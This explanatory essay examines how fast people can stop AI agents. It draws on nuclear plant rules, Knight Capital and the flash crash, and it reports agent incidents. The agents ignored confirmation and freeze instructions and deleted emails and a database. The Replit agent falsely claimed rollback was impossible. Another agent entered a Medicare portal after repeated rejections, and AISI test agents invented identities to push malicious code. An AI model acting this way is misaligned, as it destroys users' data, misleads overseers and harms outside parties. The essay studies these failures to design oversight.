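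Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on making AI do what people want. In February 2026 she had OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini, go through her crowded inbox. ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails* reports that she had asked it only to suggest what to delete or archive, and had told it to confirm before acting.

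The agent began deleting emails anyway. Yue sent several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it didn't. She had to run to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb", she wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). By then the agent had deleted more than 200 emails, according to Dataconomy. It isn't clear how many she recovered.

Yue noticed the problem and knew what to do while most of the damage was still avoidable. The only failure was in the last term of the timing condition, the time an intervention takes to work. Her messages may have waited in a queue until the agent finished what it was doing, as typed corrections do in Claude Code, or the agent may have read them and carried on. Either way, sending more messages would not have helped.

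The harm also built up gradually, whereas PocketOS lost everything with one request. Suppose the agent deleted one email per second and Yue noticed after 20 seconds. A stop button on her phone that worked within 5 seconds would have limited the loss to 25 emails. If she had instead needed three minutes to reach the computer, she would have lost 200. When harm builds up this way, even a late stop is useful, but each second of delay adds to the loss.

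Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* gives Yue's explanation of why the agent didn't ask first. She had tested it on a small "toy" inbox, and believes that her much larger real inbox triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses its earlier conversation because a model can take in only so much text at once. The condensed version apparently left out the instruction to confirm.

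If Yue is right, the requirement to get her approval existed only as a sentence in the agent's working text, and it was lost when the agent shortened that text. A requirement enforced by the email software would have stayed in place. Better still, Yue could have given the agent permission to read her email but not to delete it. The agent could still have suggested deletions.

The agent had worked well on the test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. But if the volume of email caused the failure, no amount of testing on a small inbox could have revealed it. An agent's record is good evidence only for work that resembles what it has already done, which is a practical problem for the Singapore Consensus's idea of relaxing oversight for agents that have proved reliable.

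### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was using Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code, to build an app with a database of business contacts. Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), and later ordered a complete freeze. He then returned to find that the agent had erased the database, according to a news report reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Tom's Hardware places the discovery on the ninth day of the project.

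The speed of the deletion hardly matters, because Lemkin wasn't there to stop it. His absence was only part of the problem, since the agent had also ignored an explicit instruction, as Yue's did. He might have caught the mistake if he had watched the screen for all nine days, but he would have lost most of the benefit of having an agent.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, was impossible. This was false. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin reported that the rollback worked. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already said rollbacks cover database changes.

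The false answer could have done more damage than the deletion. A Replit rollback discards everything done since the saved state. If Lemkin had believed the agent and spent a week re-entering his contacts, a rollback afterward would have erased that work. People deciding how to respond to a mistake should check the documentation or ask the company, because the agent that made it may not know what is recoverable.

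Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced changes including automatic separation of test and live databases, improvements to rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not touch live code (Fortune, 2025). The separation should keep an agent working on the test version from reaching the live data. The planning mode does what Lemkin's freeze was supposed to do, without relying on the agent to obey.

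Lemkin and PocketOS were lucky that what they lost was recoverable. ASD, an Australian government agency responsible for cybersecurity, describes a smaller case in which the damage was permanent (ASD, 2026). An AI assistant that was booking gym classes for its user removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back. A backup of the user's files would not have helped, since the list belonged to the gym. Asking the user first might have helped, but only if the question mentioned the other customer, since the user would presumably have said yes to "Shall I book the class?"

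### The Medicare portal

It can also take weeks for anyone to find out that an agent has done something wrong. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The Australian government heard about it in September.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament. An internal OpenAI agent, without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian time, it got into the Medicare portal instead.

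OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42 am on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where the agency's staff found it the next afternoon.

| Period | Length | Cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | at most 54 days | OpenAI had not discovered the access |
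| 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 days | OpenAI knew but had not told the agency |
| 10 to 11 September | 35.5 hours | nobody at the agency had read the email |
| 11 to 15 September | 4 days | the agency was confirming the flaw |

The first two periods total 83 days. The more common figure is 84 days, measured from the American date of the access (18 June) to the Australian date of the email.

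OpenAI might have taken even longer to discover the Medicare access if another of its agents hadn't broken into the technology company Hugging Face in July. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the access while reviewing older activity after that break-in. OpenAI was slow to notice the break-in too. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* quotes people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI learned of the attack well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI.

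In its email, OpenAI said the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the model had seen patient records or passwords, deleted anything, or kept access. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) says the activity also involved systems linked to three other public bodies.

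Some researchers doubted whether the agent had hacked anything, though this doesn't change how long the access took to come to light. Martin (2026) reported on 25 September, in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, that the portal's archived code directed visitors to an address that required no login. But the email, which ministers released a few days later, describes the model making the server carry out instructions, which is more than opening an unprotected page. OpenAI acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had used the websites in ways they were not authorised to.

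The timing condition has two deadlines here. The first passed within about an hour, because once an agent has read a file, nobody can undo the disclosure to its developer. The second was the moment when someone more dangerous might find the same flaw. OpenAI knew for 29 days before Services Australia did, which created an avoidable risk of missing that deadline. OpenAI had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, but has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

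Having people watch every run would not have been practical. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and one person would need almost 32 years without sleep to spend a second on each of a billion runs. Restricting the agent to relevant websites might not have worked either, because a Medicare statistics portal is an obvious place to research medical spending.

An escalation trigger seems more promising. It could pause any agent that keeps trying after a website has rejected its requests several times. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the portal had repeatedly rejected the agent's requests before the agent found a way around. The trigger would sometimes pause an agent that had only mistyped a password, but that would do little harm in a training run.

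OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company would now report such incidents immediately and had a system for "immediate intervention". White also reports, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, that Kwon admitted OpenAI should have gone directly to government officials. Doing so would have avoided the day and a half in the inbox, but OpenAI itself was responsible for the two longest delays.

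### Unsanctioned actions in a British cyber test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge inside a simulated network. In 10 of the 122 runs, which used seven models, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

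In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

AISI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it had given the agents internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous requests. The agents had not broken out of their test environment. AISI had not told them to stay off the open internet or to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. That mistake can't fully explain the misbehavior, since some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

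The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. The team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour. By then, some of the activity had been going on for up to three days. The alert was partly luck, because the unusual connection set it off. An agent doing the same things over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

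An approval gate run by someone outside the test protected the open-source project. Nothing could enter the code until a maintainer accepted it, so the agent's speed gave it no advantage. In Anthropic's trial, people approved most of the dangerous commands, but maintainers routinely turn down code from strangers and have to live with whatever they accept. They also aren't usually in the middle of another job that a quick approval would let them finish. One refusal doesn't show how often maintainers would catch such code, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

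AISI concluded that it needed tighter limits on internet access, monitoring that can block actions while a test is running, and tests designed for agents that may exceed their instructions. None of these changes requires people to approve more of the agents' actions. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the changes were in place by 1 October and that AISI could resume most of its testing.

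### Why these cases don't give a rate

These incidents are not evidence that agents often destroy data. The PocketOS, Replit and OpenClaw cases became known because the people affected posted about them, and Yue's job at Meta helped her post reach almost 10 million views. Someone who loses a file to an agent and restores it ten minutes later has little reason to tell anyone, and the dangerous commands that auto mode blocks don't make the news. Some harm is also missing because nobody has discovered it. The Medicare access would have gone unnoticed without OpenAI's review.

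The cases also don't give a failure rate, because the number of times agents have done similar work safely is unknown. Ten deleted databases would be a rate of one in a million if agents had worked on databases ten million times, but one in a billion for ten billion times. Nor do the cases establish which kind of failure is most common. A database deleted in nine seconds makes a better headline than a failure by an agent left unattended for a weekend, so fast failures may be overrepresented.

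AISI's test has a known number of runs, so we can calculate how often agents misbehaved. They did so in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 percent, and Mythos 5 alone did so in 9 of 43, or 21 percent. But these agents had their filters off and were working on a hard and sometimes faulty task. The runs also weren't independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them, so one agent's misbehaviour may have contributed to several of the counted runs.

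Hosting companies such as Railway and Replit could better estimate how often agents delete customers' data. They could divide the number of requests to restore data that an agent deleted by the number of sessions in which an agent could have deleted data. This would miss customers who restored the data themselves or never noticed the loss, but it would not depend on who decided to post about it.

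## Reactors and stock exchanges: deciding in advance when a person is too slow

At PocketOS, nobody could have stopped the deletion once it started. Designers of nuclear plants expect some accidents to move too fast for the staff to handle, so they leave the first response to machines. Brokers and stock exchanges have similar arrangements for trading.

### The 30-minute rule

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a plant to get through roughly the first 30 minutes of an accident without operator help. According to ONR's guide for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), safety systems should start automatically if a fault needs a faster response. For example, if a reactor needs extra cooling water within ten minutes of a pipe break, an automatic system has to supply it from a tank that holds enough to last until the operators can take over.

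The rule exists because operators are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they are under stress, many alarms are sounding, and they don't yet know what has happened. The 30-minute figure is a design principle that requires engineers to build safety systems large enough to work unaided. ONR did not get it by measuring how long operators need, which would differ between plants and accidents.

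The guide divides the operators' response into two phases. In the first they detect the fault, diagnose it and plan what to do, and in the second they carry out the plan. Analysts assessing a plant's safety can't assume that the second phase starts less than 30 minutes after the alarm, even if the operators would probably be ready sooner.

Suppose the alarm sounds one minute after a fault begins, diagnosis and planning take 12 minutes, and the action takes 5. The operators could be ready at minute 13, but the analysis assumes they start at minute 31, 30 minutes after the alarm, and finish at minute 36. The extra 18 minutes are a margin in case diagnosis takes longer than expected. The design is acceptable only if the plant can safely wait until minute 36. If diagnosis and planning were expected to take 40 minutes, the analysis would use that estimate instead of 30 minutes, and the operators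 would finish at minute 46.

Operators can still act during the first 30 minutes. They can start a safety system early or step in when one has failed, but they should not be able to switch off a system that is working correctly and still needed. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to let people stop it at any moment but make it hard to turn off its limits in a hurry.

ONR accepts shorter times when the decision is simple. A crane driver who hears an alarm is already in control of the crane, has few possible faults to consider, and always responds by stopping. The driver has very little to diagnose, so may not need half an hour.

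Regulators differ on when to start counting the operators' 30 minutes. WENRA, the association of western European regulators, counts from the event that starts the accident, while ONR counts from the moment the operators learn of it. ONR says the two are usually close together, but if the instruments took four minutes to detect a fault, the operators would have 26 minutes under WENRA's rule and 30 under ONR's. The choice would matter much more for AI agents, since OpenAI took weeks to discover the Medicare access.

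The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests allowing at least 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant. ONR has no 60-minute figure. When the control room sends someone out to turn a valve, the analysis must allow at least 30 minutes for diagnosis, plus the time to pass on the message, walk to the valve and turn it.

The main US standard is ANSI/ANS-58.8, published by the American Nuclear Society. Its first edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), set minimum response times for deciding whether operators could perform a safety action or it had to be automated. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* describes these as simple rules for early design work, with deliberately cautious margins. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants*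 (2019), covers how a plant should calculate, validate and document the time its manual actions require.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered imposing its own time criterion. NRC's *Item B-17* records that the agency identified the issue in 1978 and closed it in 2000 without new requirements, because better training, simulators, emergency procedures and plant reviews had addressed the concern. The NRC's 1982 analysis assumed that trained operators would fail about once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period of an accident and once in 1,000 later on, compared with once in 10,000 for automatic controls. The NRC called the uncertainties in this analysis very large.

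### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its computers bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes while its staff tried to find out why. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

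Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that morning. A technician copied it to only seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the market, and nobody checked. The eighth server still had an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so customers' orders started the old feature on that server.

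Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold the number of shares the customer wanted. But in 2005, Knight had moved the part of the program that counted the shares and never retested Power Peg. The server therefore kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests.

From 8:01 am, almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had time to find the mistake before it cost anything, but it hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

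After the market opened, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Senior staff could see a large position building in one of the firm's accounts, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from because the account collected shares from several sources. The risk-monitoring program gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the account's limit, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

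Knight's technicians tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse. The technicians were acting on partial information while the firm lost money every second, and the 30-minute rule is meant to prevent this kind of early mistake.

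Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute while it was trading. Stopping would have been the right response whatever the cause, as it is for the crane driver. But Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its staff left the system connected while they looked for the fault.

An automatic limit could have stopped the trading without anyone having to find the cause. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but not connected it to anything that could block orders. By the end, the firm held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. The positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, and at that rate the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. Even a $200 million limit, which ordinary business would have been less likely to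 reach, would have stopped the trading after about 80 seconds.

### Checks before an order reaches the market

SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to have such limits. Their systems must block orders that would exceed a preset amount of credit or capital, and orders that appear to be duplicates or have an unreasonable price or size. Each broker sets the amounts. The rule also requires a review at least once a year and a certificate from the chief executive.

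The rule already applied to Knight in August 2012. The firm had reviewed its controls and decided that they complied, without considering what would happen if the software that sent out orders malfunctioned. Its price check didn't cover the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). A company could make the same mistake with an AI agent's spending limit if it shows the limit on a dashboard but doesn't block payments that exceed it.

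### A five-second pause in the flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered in little more than half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official report on the event by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures that track the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

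The program responded to its own effects. As other traders bought the contracts and resold them, volume rose, which made the program sell faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) reprints the official report's comparison with an earlier sale of similar size by the same company. That sale used some manual trading and programs that considered price and time, and it took more than 5 hours to sell 75,000 contracts, compared with 20 minutes for this one.

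By 2:45:28, buy orders for the E-mini had fallen to less than 1 percent of that morning's level. In testimony for CME Group, which runs the exchange, Duffy (2010) said the price then dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. The exchange's software automatically paused trading for five seconds. During the pause, traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. Trading resumed with an auction, and the price stabilised and soon began to recover.

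The five-second pause was too short for anyone to work out what had caused the crash, but it gave buyers time to place orders. It helped even though nobody had found or stopped the selling program. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program continued until 2:51, by then selling into a rising market.

One episode can't prove that prices would have kept falling without the pause. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with the recovery, but CME also designed it. Some individual shares, which had no common system of pauses at the time, kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60 percent away from those a few minutes earlier. This difference between the E-mini and those shares is some evidence that the pause helped, although buyers may have been scarcer for the shares anyway. An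 advisory committee judged that the pause had worked well but that five seconds might not be enough after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

US exchanges now use a system called limit up-limit down, which sets price bands for individual shares. It averages each share's price over the previous five minutes and prevents trades too far from that average (Federal Register, 2024). The usual limit is 5 percent for large companies and 10 percent for smaller ones. If a large company's shares have averaged $25, they can trade between $23.75 and $26.25.

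When the lowest price at which anyone will sell falls to the lower band, traders have 15 seconds to complete or cancel the orders at that price. If they don't, trading stops for five minutes, according to the LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), and the exchange can extend the pause by another five. FindKnowDo's *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading* reports that in 2026 the exchanges proposed similar protection for trading between 9 pm and 4 am.

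### People set the limits and machines enforce them

People set the limits for reactors, brokers and exchanges in advance, when they can spend months debating them, and machines then apply those limits within a fraction of a second. This also saves a lot of human input. Knight's $2 million limit took one decision, and the software could have applied it to all 4 million trades if Knight had connected it.

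The industries differ in how they restart. The E-mini resumed trading automatically, which was reasonable because buyers could correct the price once they had time to place orders. An AI agent that restarts with the same misunderstanding will probably make the same mistake again, so a person should first find out what went wrong and correct it. This takes more time and information than pressing "continue".

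### Circuit breakers for AI agents

Several recent proposals would apply these methods to AI agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests circuit breakers for economies in which agents trade with each other. These would first slow unusually active agents or charge them more, and would pause all non-essential activity only as a last resort. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting market action, to give companies and regulators more time to respond.

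*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes limits for agents that manage a company's servers. Each agent has a budget for tool calls, changes, text and money. A circuit breaker hands the problem to a person if the agent repeatedly fails to repair the same thing, keeps requesting forbidden actions, or makes a change that doesn't help. The agent can read live systems freely, but it needs approval to change anything on them and can't delete anything.

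Most of the tests so far involve trading. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) first measured how three language models reacted to a fake headline saying the SEC was investigating a company. The models sold in 77 to 100 percent of cases, and almost always sold all their shares. Wang and Saxena then built a simulated market with hundreds of agents that behaved the same way, each making a decision every four minutes.

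With 400 agents, the headline caused a crash (a fall of at least 5 percent) in every run. On average, the price at its lowest point was about 9.6 percent below the starting price. The researchers then added a rule that froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without waiting for a language model to decide. This reduced the average fall to 1.1 percent. The exchanges' own price bands, which are based on a five-minute average price, didn't trigger a pause in any of the 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' sales arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

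The effect of a limit also depends on what it makes the agent do. In one version, an agent that had lost 3 percent stopped trading, while in another it sold its shares, as investors' "stop-loss" orders do. Those sales pushed the price down and forced other agents to sell, and in 400 of 450 simulated shocks the price fell by more than half.

The agents in the simulation were more alike than real ones would be. When each agent had its own decision interval, between one and ten minutes, the headline caused a crash in only 13 percent of runs with 400 agents, but still in 97 percent of runs with 600. The simulated market also included traders who always knew what the company was worth, so we can learn little from it about crashes in which nobody knows the company's value.

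*TradeGauntlet* (2026) tested automatic checks on the orders of two Claude models in a simulated market. When the agents offered both to buy and to sell, they sometimes accidentally traded with themselves, which can look like faked activity. The checks eliminated these self-trades. A one-sentence reminder about proper conduct also helped Claude Sonnet 5.5, a little over half as much as the checks did, although both estimates are imprecise.

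There is less evidence from agents in actual use. *AllPath* (2026) describes a deployed trading agent that can revise its own strategy. If its account falls too far below its peak, the agent needs human approval for further revisions until a person resets it. The account never fell that far, so the deployment didn't test this rule. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), AI models bet on real events from separate $10,000 accounts and could put at most 15 percent of an account into any one market. They couldn't borrow or transfer money between accounts, so no agent could lose more than $10,000.

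### Harms that a limit would miss

Reactor designers work from a catalogue of accidents that a plant must withstand, and ONR applies the 30-minute rule only to those. AI agents have no such catalogue. A developer who types "fix the failing tests" can't list every command the agent might run, and an automatic rule can't block a danger nobody has described.

One way around this is to limit the amount of harm, whatever the cause. Knight didn't have to foresee that Power Peg would restart, because a limit on its total position would have stopped the trading anyway. If Summer Yue's email software had allowed the agent ten deletions an hour, she would have lost ten emails instead of more than 200, regardless of why the agent ignored her.

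But this works only when harm builds up. PocketOS lost its database through a single request, which no reasonable limit on the number of requests would have stopped, and an agent needs to send a stolen password only once to do harm. A compulsory delay like the one Railway introduced is more useful against deletions. It works like the 30-minute rule, because the data survives for a set time without anyone having to act. A delay would help with the stolen password only if someone noticed the message before it left.

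Limits also stop legitimate work. In a calm hour, Wang and Saxena's rule halted 400 agents 0.6 times on average with one model and 2.4 times with another. That is about 4 and 16 false alarms over a six-and-a-half-hour trading day. A looser threshold reduced them to roughly 1 and 10 a day. A person who had to approve every restart might soon do it as automatically as people approve permission prompts.

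A limit of 20 deleted records an hour on the online shop's database would prevent an accidental wipe, but it would also block a routine clean-up of 5,000 abandoned shopping baskets. After a few interruptions like this, the developer might raise the limit to 10,000, and an agent could then delete every order from a small shop without reaching the limit. A separate limit for customer orders would prevent this, but someone has to think of it before the accident. Stopping can also do harm, as it did when Waymo's cars waited at dark traffic lights.
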